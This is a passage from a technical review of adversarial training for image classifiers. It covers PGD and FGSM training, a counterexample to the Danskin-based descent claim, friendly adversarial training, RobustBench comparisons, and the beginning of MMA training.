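Their accuracy figures suggest the search was good but incomplete. On MNIST, the trained network's accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack they used in training, 45.8% under 20 steps, and 44.04% under Croce and Hein's later AutoAttack test. AutoAttack therefore fooled the network on about six more of every hundred test images than the training attack did. That is enough to invalidate a strict guarantee, but the model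 kept most of its measured robustness.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD is expensive. Training against a k-step attack takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training, so seven steps make it eight times as long. A cheaper choice is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of the full size ε:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

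FGSM has the same objective as PGD but searches less thoroughly. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, against each attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They tested both the best checkpoint (the saved copy of the model that did best on held-out images) and the last one. The figures below are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Training attack | Checkpoint | No attack | FGSM | 10-step PGD | APGD |
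|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Best | 81.96 | 94.26 | 42.64 | 41.56 |
| FGSM | Last | 75.43 | 94.22 | 1.49 | 0.00 |
| 10-step PGD | Best | 83.71 | 51.98 | 46.74 | 44.36 |
| 10-step PGD | Last | 83.21 | 47.39 | 39.90 | 42.62 |

The FGSM-trained model lost all its robustness to APGD, the automatic version of PGD, while its accuracy against FGSM hardly changed. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The PGD-trained model declined far less, and its decline is an example of a separate problem, robust overfitting. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, since the last PGD-trained checkpoint did better against APGD than against plain 10-step PGD, even though APGD is normally the stronger attack.

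A defender who tested only with FGSM would have missed the collapse. At the last checkpoint, the model correctly classified 94.22% of FGSM-altered images but only 75.43% of unaltered ones, so FGSM was making images easier to classify. Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own FGSM-trained networks. They explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of altered images, which the network can learn to recognise without becoming robust to anything else. They add that FGSM can be a reasonable training attack when ε is small, because the loss is then often close to linear within the ball and one step lands near the points PGD would find.

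Their wide FGSM-trained network also shows that the guarantee doesn't hold when the search misses the worst-case perturbations. Its average loss on attacked training images was 0.00557, about a quarter of the PGD-trained network's. If that had been the true worst-case average, at most 0.8% of the training images could have been vulnerable. But the network classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD.

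These results are strong evidence against an inner attack that can't find the errors in the ball, but weaker evidence against friendly adversarial training, which selects a low-loss error by design. FGSM fails because it misses errors, whereas a friendly search that works properly always returns an error if the ball contains one that meets its confidence threshold.

### Danskin's theorem

After the inner attack finds a worst point, the defender has to change the model's parameters θ to reduce the worst-case loss. Usually the defender computes the gradient of the loss at that point and steps in the opposite direction. It isn't obvious that this works, because changing θ may make a different point the worst one.

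Mądry and colleagues justify the step with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. For a single input, write φ(θ) for the highest loss in the ball and S*(θ) for the set of all points that reach it. If the loss changes smoothly enough with θ, the slope of φ in any direction h is

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{x^* \in S^*(\theta)} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x^*), y\big)$$

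If there is only one worst point, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss at that point. The defender can then treat the altered image as an ordinary training example, and a small enough gradient step is guaranteed to reduce the worst-case loss. There is no such guarantee for a step that uses the gradient at any other point.

The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for real networks. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so has a kink. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. A bigger problem, which *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes, is that PGD fails to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local peak is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. By this argument,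 the step helps against the adversarial example that PGD found but does not protect the rest of the ball.

### The counterexample

Mądry and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that when several points tie for the highest loss, a small enough step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false, because the step can raise the worst-case loss however small the learning rate.

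Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a set of lecture slides by one of Latorre's co-authors, gives the simplest case. Suppose the model has one parameter θ, the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ. The attacker's best choice gives

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{-1 \le \delta \le 1} \theta\delta = |\theta|$$

At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ, so every δ is a worst point. If the inner attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a step of size η moves θ to −η. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises from zero to η. This happens for any positive η.

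In the original proof, Mądry and colleagues took h to be the gradient at the chosen point, showed that φ rises in the direction h, and wrongly inferred that φ must fall in the direction −h. That would be true of a smooth function, but |θ| has a corner at zero and rises on both sides.

The parameter in this example is already at its best value, so no step could have helped. A second parameter gives a case where the defender overlooks a step that would help. Suppose that two perturbations have losses of v + 2u and v − 2u, where u and v are the model's parameters, and that u is currently 0. Both losses equal v, so the perturbations tie. The gradient at the first is 2 for u and 1 for v, so a step of size η changes the losses as follows:

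| Parameters | Loss at first perturbation | Loss at second perturbation | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | v | v | v |
| After a step against the first | v − 5η | v + 3η | v + 3η |
| After a step that lowers only v | v − η | v − η | v − η |

According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the flaw is that the first step repairs one weakness by making another worse. The better step uses the average of the two gradients, in which the changes to u cancel. The defender has to know about both perturbations to find this step.

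Exact ties may be rare, but near ties can cause the same trouble. If u is 0.01, the first perturbation is the only worst point, and Danskin's theorem guarantees that a small enough step reduces the worst-case loss, but in this example any step size above about 0.013 raises it. Mądry and colleagues found many peaks that are far apart but have similar losses, which suggests that near ties are common. Slides for a talk on Robey and colleagues' work report similar measurements and conclude that optimised perturbations are typically not unique.

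### Does the flaw matter in practice?

Latorre and colleagues proposed a replacement called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes several high-loss perturbations and combines them to find a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. According to *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, DDi was more stable than PGD and made CIFAR-10 models robust faster in the early stages of training. These gains were on networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's internal signals. PGD still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, which are closer to what people normally use. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this. Cevher writes that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter".

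Adversarial training may still work because the defender attacks the model again after every update. In the example with two parameters, the first step leaves the second perturbation as the worst point. If the next inner attack finds it, the next step returns u to 0 and lowers v again. After both steps the worst-case loss is v − 2η, so it has fallen overall despite the temporary rise. Mądry and colleagues also start PGD from a new random point each time they return to an image, so the search can find different peaks. Neither fact proves that training a deep network will succeed, but together they show how the method can usually work even though the statement about single steps is false. They also suggest why a weak inner attack is so damaging, since a defender who never finds the second perturbation can't correct the first step.

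The counterexample therefore removes a proof but doesn't affect the experimental evidence for PGD training. It also gives little support to either proposal for changing the inner attack, because the margin can have ties as well, and choosing a lower-loss error still gives the defender only one point out of many.

### When training on the worst case lowers robust accuracy

A defender may find the worst point, lower its loss and still end up with a worse model. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn to classify unaltered images. Larger networks in their experiments avoided this. The min-max objective can favour a model that ignores its input. If such a model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, its loss is 2.30 at every point in every ball. The objective ranks it above a model that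 classifies most unaltered images correctly but has an average worst-case loss of 3.

The amount of training data also matters. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the attacker may brighten or darken the bird but not the background. With 20 training images, the average robust error (the percentage of test images the model gets wrong under attack) was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after standard training. The researchers stopped training when robust error on held-out images was lowest in both cases, and the gap was wider without this early stopping.

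With two classes, the highest loss and the highest margin occur at the same point, so using the attacker's objective would have changed nothing, and a badly chosen surrogate can't explain this result. A weak inner attack is also unlikely to explain it, since the researchers tried 33 lighting levels for each training image and used the worst.

Clarysse and colleagues explain the effect by splitting robust error into two parts. A model can fail because it gets the unaltered image wrong or because the attack changes its answer. On Waterbirds, adversarial training reduced the second kind of failure but increased the first by more. It also raised robust error in four other networks they trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with an attacker who could black out a 2 × 2 square. In one of them, a VGG11, the attack changed the answer on 34% of images, down from 43%, while the error on unaltered images rose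 from 40% to 48%. Robust error rose from 55% to 63% because fewer images failed in both ways. In the other three networks, it rose by 2 to 6 points.

They also proved that this happens in a simple linear model. One coordinate of each input carries the true signal and separates the two classes by a distance r, while all the other coordinates are random noise. The attacker can change only the signal. Training on the worst case moves every example towards the other class by ε_train, which shrinks the apparent separation to r − 2ε_train. The classifier then relies less on the signal and more on chance patterns in the noise. When there are fewer examples than noise coordinates, its robust error is

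$$\Phi\left(-\,\frac{r/2 - \varepsilon_{\text{train}}}{\tilde{\varphi}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ̃ is a positive number that depends on the training sample but not on ε_train. The error rises steadily with ε_train. For example, if r is 12 and φ̃ is 2, increasing ε_train from 0 to 4 raises the robust error from 0.1% to 15.9%.

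On the 500 CIFAR-10 images, a more thorough search for the most damaging square during training also made robust error worse. Clarysse and colleagues point out that research on catastrophic overfitting would suggest the opposite. The result gives some support to the idea behind friendly adversarial training, that the hardest examples can be too hard to learn from. But their attacks visibly remove evidence about the class, unlike the small pixel changes in most of this literature, and the effect depends on having very little data. On Waterbirds, adversarial training hurt with fewer than about 200 images and helped once there were enough.

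### Current practice

Loss maximisation is still the standard starting point. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe ordinary adversarial training as a min-max problem whose inner part finds the most harmful perturbation, defined as the one with the highest loss. They extend existing methods with a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. *AT-Field*, presented at AAAI in January 2026, also describes the zero-sum game as a common model of adversarial training, but criticises it for relying on strong assumptions. It includes a proof that interactions between training samples in different batches can make gradient descent cycle, so the training loss may never settle.

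Jin and colleagues also make the assumption that Robey and colleagues object to. They measure robust error by checking the model's answer only at the highest-loss point, yet they say that this measure requires the model to classify the entire ball correctly. That is true with two classes, but it can be false with ten classes and cross-entropy, as when a ball contains A and B but not C.

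## Friendly adversarial training: a defence that copies the attacker

Zhang and colleagues' friendly adversarial training keeps the outer loop of the standard defence but changes the inner attack to find an input that the model only just misclassifies. In their main experiments, this raised accuracy on unaltered images by about two points and hardly changed accuracy under PGD. When other researchers tested the same rule with AutoAttack, they found that it lowered robust accuracy by about two points.

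### The friendly objective

The defender trains on the lowest-loss input in the ball whose negative margin M is at least ρ. On that input, the model gives some wrong class at least e^ρ times (about 1.11 times for ρ = 0.1) the probability of the true class.

If the ball contains no such input, the rule has no solution, so Zhang and colleagues use the highest-loss input, as the standard defence does. The two methods therefore differ only on images that the inner attack can currently make the model misclassify.

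An appendix gives a second version, in which ρ is the gap between the two probabilities instead of the logarithm of their ratio. The two versions can give different results for the same input. At point B in the earlier ten-class example, where the wrong class has probability 0.55 and the true class 0.45, the log-ratio is 0.20 and the gap is 0.10. With ρ = 0.15, B qualifies under the first version but not the second.

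### Early-stopped PGD

Nobody solves this problem exactly either. Zhang and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm they call PGD-K-τ, where K is the maximum number of steps and τ is the number of extra steps allowed after the first error. It works as follows:

1. Start from the unaltered image.
2. Check the model's answer. If it is wrong and no extra steps are left, stop and return the current image. If it is wrong and extra steps remain, use one up.
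3. Take an ordinary PGD step, which raises the cross-entropy, and clip the result back into the ball.
4. Go back to step 2, unless the search has already taken K steps.

The table shows how many steps different searches take on three imaginary images, and whether the model classifies the returned image correctly. We assume that once an attack fools the model, further steps keep it fooled.

| Search | Model fails after 1 step | Model fails after 4 steps | Model survives all 10 steps |
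|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 3 steps, wrong | 3 steps, right | 3 steps, right |
| PGD-10-0 | 1 step, wrong | 4 steps, wrong | 10 steps, right |
| PGD-10-1 | 2 steps, wrong | 5 steps, wrong | 10 steps, right |
| PGD-10 | 10 steps, wrong | 10 steps, wrong | 10 steps, right |

When τ equals K, the search never stops early and the method becomes standard adversarial training. *Friendly Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues' guide to their code, gives τ = 10 as the setting that recovers the conventional methods. Training with a small τ also takes less computation, because each skipped step saves a gradient calculation.

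The algorithm only loosely approximates the objective. It always steps in the direction that raises cross-entropy and returns the first error it reaches, or one a few steps later, although a lower-loss error may lie elsewhere in the ball. Zhang and colleagues treat τ times the step size as an approximation to ρ, but the step size is a change in pixel brightness and ρ is a difference in loss, so the relation between them depends on how steep the loss is around each image. The steps are also coarse. In the main experiments the step size was 0.007 and ε was 0.031, so a pixel that kept moving in one direction reached the edge of the ball on its fifth step.

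The friendly objective requires a misclassified input, so in principle it fixes the failure in which a loss-maximising search returns a correctly classified input (point A) and overlooks an error (point B). Early-stopped PGD fixes this only if its path to A happens to pass through an error. Otherwise, standard and early-stopped PGD both return A. Early stopping weakens the standard attack, but it doesn't make it search for misclassification as an attack on the margin does.

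### How it differs from a weak attack

A defender could also get easier training examples by using fewer PGD steps. In the table, the model still classifies the second image correctly after three steps (PGD-3) but misclassifies it after a fourth. A defender using PGD-3 would therefore train on a point that the model already gets right and miss the nearby error.

The friendly rule limits how severe the training examples are, but not the effort put into finding them. Early-stopped PGD still takes all ten steps if necessary. From the same starting point, it follows the same path as ordinary PGD until the first error, so with τ = 0 it finds an error whenever ordinary PGD ends on one. It also finds errors that ordinary PGD passes through and leaves again.

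This difference helps explain why friendly training can avoid the catastrophic overfitting that one-step attacks cause. If a model resists the first few steps, the friendly rule continues the search. The protection still depends on what K steps of cross-entropy PGD can find, and both methods miss errors off that path.

### The curriculum argument

Zhang and colleagues gave two reasons for their method. The first was that it is consistent with how attackers behave, though the objectives used in published attacks give this little support. The second was curriculum learning, the idea that a model learns better if its training examples start easy and become harder. They argued that severe adversarial examples can make learning extremely difficult at the start, when the model has barely learned to classify ordinary images.

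Friendly training starts gently because, with τ = 0, the search returns an image unchanged if the model already gets it wrong. An untrained ten-class network gets about nine images in ten wrong, so the first stage is almost the same as ordinary training on unaltered images. As the model improves, the search needs more steps to find an image the model misclassifies. Zhang and colleagues recorded this rise on three networks and saw a further small jump each time they lowered the learning rate, at epochs 60 and 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). GAIRAT, a later defence, uses the same kind of step count to weight each image.

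Earlier curriculum methods needed someone to decide when to make the attack harder. Curriculum adversarial training raises the number of PGD steps on a schedule, and dynamic adversarial training controls how close the inner search must come to a peak. Friendly adversarial training adjusts the step count automatically, which Zhang and colleagues present as an advantage, but someone still has to choose a schedule for τ, which controls how much the attack is softened. In their main experiments, they raised τ from 0 to 1 at epoch 50 and to 2 at epoch 90, and they used other schedules for other versions.

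A rising step count means that the model is becoming harder to fool, but ordinary adversarial training has that effect too. A test of the curriculum argument would start with easy examples and then move to full-strength attacks. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They trained standard models on CIFAR-10 while increasing ε from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 of 110 epochs. For a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was between 48.17% and 48.48%, compared with 48.51% without the gradual increase. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by less than 0.3 points. Results were similar for a larger network, with gains on unaltered images of up to 0.7 points.

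This curriculum is different and lasts for a smaller part of training, but it suggests that an easy start by itself does little. Under the friendly rule, attacks on the images that fool the model never reach full strength, since τ rises only to about 2 out of 10. The rule's larger effect on accuracy probably comes from keeping those attacks weak throughout training.

### Cross-over mixture

Zhang and colleagues also describe how severe examples could harm training through what they call cross-over mixture. A strong attack on a picture of a bird may push it far past the decision boundary, into the region where the model represents deer. The defender then has to fit altered birds and unaltered deer in the same region with different labels, and the same problem arises in reverse if strong attacks push deer towards birds. An attack that stops just past the boundary causes much less overlap.

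They illustrated this with an eight-layer network and two CIFAR-10 classes, birds and deer. After a warm-up on unaltered images, they reduced the outputs of the network's later layers to two dimensions and plotted them for unaltered images, images altered by 20-step PGD, and images altered by an early-stopped version with τ = 0. The classes were separate for the unaltered images, badly mixed under full PGD, and only slightly mixed under the early-stopped attack. Plots of deer, horses and trucks from a larger network trained on all ten classes looked similar.

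The overlap in these plots is expected, because when an attack makes a two-class network confident that a bird is a deer, the later layers must represent that bird much as they represent deer. The altered image still shows a bird, and no pixel has changed by more than 8/255. The overlap is therefore a fault in the current model's representation, and adversarial training is meant to correct it. The plots can't show whether the overlap prevents the model from learning a better representation.

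Training with larger perturbation balls gives more relevant evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε from 0.03 to 0.15 (about 8/255 to 38/255). Under standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose slightly, then fell sharply once ε passed about 0.06. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the fall began at about 0.03. Friendly training kept more accuracy at large ε on both unaltered and attacked images. With τ set to 3, friendly training also performed worse on CIFAR-10 once ε passed 0.09, as one would expect if more severe examples cause the drop.

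So attacks can be too severe to learn from, at least in large balls. One explanation is cross-over mixture, and another is that the min-max objective itself favours a model that ignores its input when the ball is large enough, as happened with the small networks of Mądry and colleagues. A softer attack would help in either case, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

### What Theorem 1 proves

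The theoretical case for the method is an upper bound on the robust error R_rob, the share of inputs that have at least one misclassified point in their perturbation ball. Theorem 1 applies to any classifier and to any non-negative loss that is never below the classification error. It states that

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \mathbb{E}\,\ell^*$$

where ℓ* depends on what the ball contains. If the ball contains an error, ℓ* is the lowest loss among its errors, plus ρ. If it contains none, ℓ* is the highest loss in the ball.

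The theorem is true. A ball that contains an error adds 1 to the count of vulnerable inputs, and by assumption every error, including the one with the lowest loss, has a loss of at least 1. A ball without errors adds 0, and the loss is never negative. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 meets the assumption.

This argument shows that the second term alone is at least R_rob. Zhang and colleagues add the first term because their proof splits robust error into mistakes on unaltered images and mistakes that an attack causes. They then bound the mistakes caused by an attack by the share of balls that contain any error, which is R_rob again. The bound therefore holds without the loss on unaltered images, and the theorem gives no particular reason to expect better accuracy on them.

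The proof also works for any other error in the ball. A defender could replace the lowest loss among the errors with the highest, the average or the constant 1, and the bound would still hold. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their bound is tighter than one that uses the highest loss. This is usually true, although adding ρ can reverse the order when all the errors in a ball have nearly equal losses. But a tighter bound is not necessarily a better training objective. The tightest bound is the classification error itself, which gradient methods cannot minimise directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

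The friendly loss can carry little information about a ball, as a two-class model shows. Suppose the model classifies the unaltered image correctly but gets some other point in the ball wrong. Any path between the two points crosses the decision boundary, where the loss divided by ln 2 is exactly 1. Errors right beside the boundary have losses barely above 1, so ℓ* is practically 1 + ρ whether errors fill a tiny part of the ball or nearly all of it. With ten classes the loss at the boundary can vary, but it still depends on how many other classes are close to the true class in probability there, not on how much of the ball is misclassified.

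A low enough average of ℓ* would prove that few inputs are vulnerable. But the theorem doesn't show that training on friendly points lowers ℓ*, since correcting the error at B can leave the error at C unchanged. It also gives no guarantee about a step at the friendly point comparable to the one Danskin's theorem gives for a step at a unique worst point.

Zhang and colleagues expect friendly points to move the decision boundary "bit by bit". This is plausible because the defender attacks again after every update, and each correction can push the boundary further from the original image until it leaves the ball. Experiments are needed to determine whether this works as well as training on severe errors.

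### The original results

The main tests used wide residual networks (written WRN, followed by depth and width) on CIFAR-10. Besides standard adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues applied early stopping to two other defences, TRADES and MART. TRADES (2019) adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs for the unaltered and altered images. Raising the penalty's weight, β, usually makes the model more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. MART (2020) gives more weight to images that the model gets wrong without any attack.

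The table gives percentages of test images classified correctly. The margin attack is 30-step PGD using the negative margin instead of cross-entropy. The attacks stay within about 8/255, even when the defender trained with 16/255.

| Network and training method | No attack | 20-step PGD | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-32-10, standard | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| WRN-32-10, friendly, ε = 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
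| WRN-32-10, friendly, ε = 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES (β = 6) | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| WRN-34-10, friendly TRADES, ε = 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| WRN-34-10, friendly TRADES, ε = 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |
| WRN-34-10, MART | 83.62 | 58.24 | 53.67 |
| WRN-34-10, friendly MART, ε = 8/255 | 86.40 | 57.89 | 52.28 |
| WRN-34-10, friendly MART, ε = 16/255 | 84.39 | 59.13 | 52.85 |

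With the usual ε of 8/255, the friendly versions gained 1.7 to 2.8 points of accuracy on unaltered images. Their accuracy under PGD rose by 0.3 points in one case and fell by 0.4 and 0.6 in the others. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, which is larger than the 0.3-point rise but much smaller than the gains on unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues concluded that robustness need not compromise ordinary accuracy.

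Doubling ε to 16/255 removed most of this gain but improved robustness. The friendly WRN-32-10 then had almost the same accuracy as the standard model on unaltered images and was 4.1 points more accurate under PGD. However, the two models differ in both training method and ε, since the standard figures come from earlier work that trained with 8/255.

The 4.1-point advantage under PGD shrank to 1.9 points under the margin attack. For MART, early stopping with the larger ball raised accuracy under PGD by 0.9 points but lowered it under the margin attack by 0.8. Part of the apparent robustness was therefore specific to attacks that maximise cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with large balls, where both standard and friendly models resisted PGD much better than the margin attack. They explained that the two attacks follow different gradients and produce different kinds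 of altered images.

That explanation does not fit well with the stated aim of harmonising defence and attack. Friendly adversarial training stops the search for training images early, but the search still moves in the direction that increases cross-entropy. The trained model still has trouble with attacks that maximise a margin loss instead.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network and a ResNet-18 with every τ from 0 to 10. As τ rose, accuracy on unaltered images kept falling, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off after about τ = 2. They therefore recommend choosing τ from 0 to 3. If robust accuracy is flat beyond τ = 2, the later PGD steps reduce accuracy on unaltered images without improving robustness. However, they tested with FGSM, PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack, and robust accuracy against stronger attacks might keep rising.

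### The AutoAttack leaderboard

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, ranks models mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Four of its CIFAR-10 entries bear on the comparison, all of them using a WRN-34-10:

| Leaderboard entry | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly adversarial training | 84.52 | 53.51 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Progressive hardening | 86.84 | 50.72 |
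| Standard training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |

The scored model was probably friendly TRADES rather than the plain friendly version, so the gap of more than nine points between the first and last rows probably doesn't measure the gain from friendly examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the guide to their code, list 54.36% as the robust accuracy previously reported for this entry, which is exactly the margin-attack result for friendly TRADES trained with ε = 16/255. The type of network also matches, and the accuracy on unaltered images is within 0.2 points of the published median.

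If this identification is right, the friendly model should be compared with TRADES. It is 0.4 points worse than TRADES on unaltered images and 0.4 points better under AutoAttack. The attack on TRADES was very slightly weaker, with ε = 0.031 instead of 8/255. Differences this small mean little, because when Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with its original settings, it scored 51.85% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031, about 1.2 points below the released model.

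The entry does show that the published robustness was mostly real. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 54.36% by less than one percentage point, whereas some defences of the same period fell from over 50% to nearly zero.

Progressive hardening is a closely related method that Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner developed independently in 2020. It also stops the inner attack early, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as support for their formulation. Its model scores 6.7 points higher than the model by Mądry and colleagues under AutoAttack, and only 0.3 points lower on unaltered images. This apparently clearer benefit may not come from the method, because the two models come from different research groups and seemingly minor training settings can produce gaps of this size.

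Pang and colleagues demonstrated this with weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. They trained a WRN-34-10 by the standard method, varying only the weight decay. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.43% with a weight decay of 0.0001, 48.72% with 0.0002 (the value used in the friendly experiments), and 52.19% with 0.0005. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed close to 86%.

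With one further change, to how batch normalisation works while the defender creates altered images, standard training reached 87.38% on unaltered images and 51.93% under AutoAttack. That beats progressive hardening on both measures without stopping the attack early. TRADES also improved when retrained with the higher weight decay, averaging 85.49% and 53.94% over five runs, ahead of the friendly entry on both measures. These comparisons show that the effect of early stopping can't be isolated from the leaderboard results. Early stopping may still be useful, since it might also benefit from better settings.

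In April 2026, the friendly entry ranked 64th of 99 on RobustBench, with TRADES 67th, progressive hardening 74th and the model by Mądry and colleagues 79th. The top model had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack, but it used a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. A 2022 method based on data augmentation reached 88.71% and 57.81% with the same type of network as the friendly entry and no extra data. Both scores are more than four points above the friendly model's, so it was possible to improve on the 2020 trade-off.

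### A test with matched settings

Early stopping of the inner attack predates friendly adversarial training. Pang and colleagues credit its first use to the runner-up in the defence track of a 2018 competition. They tested Zhang and colleagues' version with the same training recipe for every model, including a weight decay of 0.0005. They started τ at 0, raised it by one at each of two epochs, as the table shows, and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD.

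| Network | Inner attack | No attack | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Full PGD | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| ResNet-18 | Early-stopped, epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| ResNet-18 | Early-stopped, epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| ResNet-18 | Early-stopped, epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |
| WRN-34-10 | Full PGD | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
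| WRN-34-10 | Early-stopped, epochs 40 and 70 | 88.29 | 56.06 | 50.19 |
| WRN-34-10 | Early-stopped, epochs 40 and 100 | 88.25 | 55.49 | 49.44 |
| WRN-34-10 | Early-stopped, epochs 60 and 100 | 88.81 | 56.41 | 49.81 |

The last two columns show why the original experiments looked so favourable. Under PGD, early stopping lowered robustness by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, so one could reasonably call the two methods equally robust. Under AutoAttack, it lowered robustness by 1.9 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons. In the last row, the two methods were almost equal under PGD, but early stopping was 2.4 points worse under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues concluded that early stopping may reduce worst-case robustness.

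They don't report repeated runs for this test, but the drop is consistent across two networks and three schedules. It is also large compared with the standard deviation of 0.1 points they measured over five runs of TRADES.

In this test, friendly training widened the gap between accuracy under cross-entropy PGD and accuracy under a varied set of attacks, although it was meant to bring the defender closer to real attackers. For the ResNet-18, the gap grew from 5.1 points to between 6.1 and 7.2, possibly because correcting mild errors along the PGD path leaves more severe errors elsewhere in the ball, where AutoAttack's other searches can reach them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

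### A different point on the trade-off

AutoAttack turned 34.0% of all test images from right to wrong for the ResNet-18 trained with full PGD, and 39.9% for the one trained with early stopping at the first schedule. For the WRN-34-10, the share rose from 33.9% to 38.1%. The friendly models recognised more ordinary images, but attacks changed their answers more often, and the second effect outweighed the first. Clarysse and colleagues found the reverse when they applied adversarial training to small data sets.

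On this evidence, friendly training at ε = 8/255 moves the model to a different, and maybe good, point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Friendly TRADES gained 1.7 points of accuracy on unaltered images and lost 0.6 under PGD. Lowering β from 6 to 1 in ordinary TRADES gave a much worse trade-off, gaining 3.7 points on unaltered images and losing 7.5 under PGD. An intermediate β might do better than these two extremes suggest, and a fair comparison would also need AutoAttack results for each setting.

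The matched test doesn't settle whether friendly adversarial training can turn its extra accuracy into more robustness than the standard method achieves. Pang and colleagues used the ordinary ball of radius 8/255, whereas the original paper got its best robustness by combining early stopping with a ball of twice that radius. The leaderboard entry probably used that combination and did about as well as TRADES, but with the older weight decay. To answer the question, someone would have to train both methods with well-chosen settings.

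Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a fraction q of inputs come from an attacker as capable as AutoAttack and the rest are unaltered. With the first schedule, the friendly ResNet-18 gains 4.00 points on the unaltered inputs and loses 1.91 on the attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall if q is below about 68%. For the WRN-34-10, the threshold is about 53%. If attacks are occasional and all mistakes are equally harmful, a service would do better with the friendly model. If successful attacks do much more harm than ordinary mistakes, as they often do in security, the threshold falls, and full PGD may be the better choice even when attacks are rare.

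## Defences fitted to one kind of attack: MMA, GAIRAT and Target Training

An attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer, within the limit on changes to the input. An attack algorithm is one way to achieve this, with its own loss and stopping rule, and an attacker who finds that one algorithm fails can try another. A defence that removes errors from the perturbation ball still works after such a switch, but one that only disrupts a particular algorithm may not, even if it scored very well against that algorithm. Friendly adversarial training did nearly as well as standard training under PGD but worse under AutoAttack. Some other defences are fitted more closely to particular attacks, and their scores can vary far more from one test to the next.

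### MMA training and the nearest error

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, based a defence on the problem that minimum-distance attacks such as FAB try to solve, which is to find the smallest change to an image that causes an error. For each image that the model classifies correctly, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training looks for this shortest successful perturbation, δ*, and tries to make it longer. The paper calls the length of δ* the margin, d, but "boundary distance" is less confusing because d measures a change to the image, whereas the negative margin M compares logits.

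Gradient descent can't work on d directly, because the parameters θ appear only in the condition that the change must cause an error (M ≥ 0). The solution is to lower M at δ*. With one parameter and one direction of change, this takes two lines to derive. The boundary point satisfies M(d(θ), θ) = 0 whatever θ is, so differentiating with respect to θ gives

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{dd}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial M}{\partial \theta} = 0, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \frac{dd}{d\theta} = -\,\frac{\partial M/\partial \theta}{\partial M/\partial \delta}$$

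M is negative before the boundary and zero on it, so ∂M/∂δ is positive there, leaving aside the case where it is zero. Any change in θ that lowers M at the old boundary point therefore increases d. The general formula in *MMA Training* is missing a minus sign, although the training method itself moves θ in the right direction. For example, if M = δ − θ, then d = θ, which grows at a rate of 1 as θ increases, but the printed formula gives −1.

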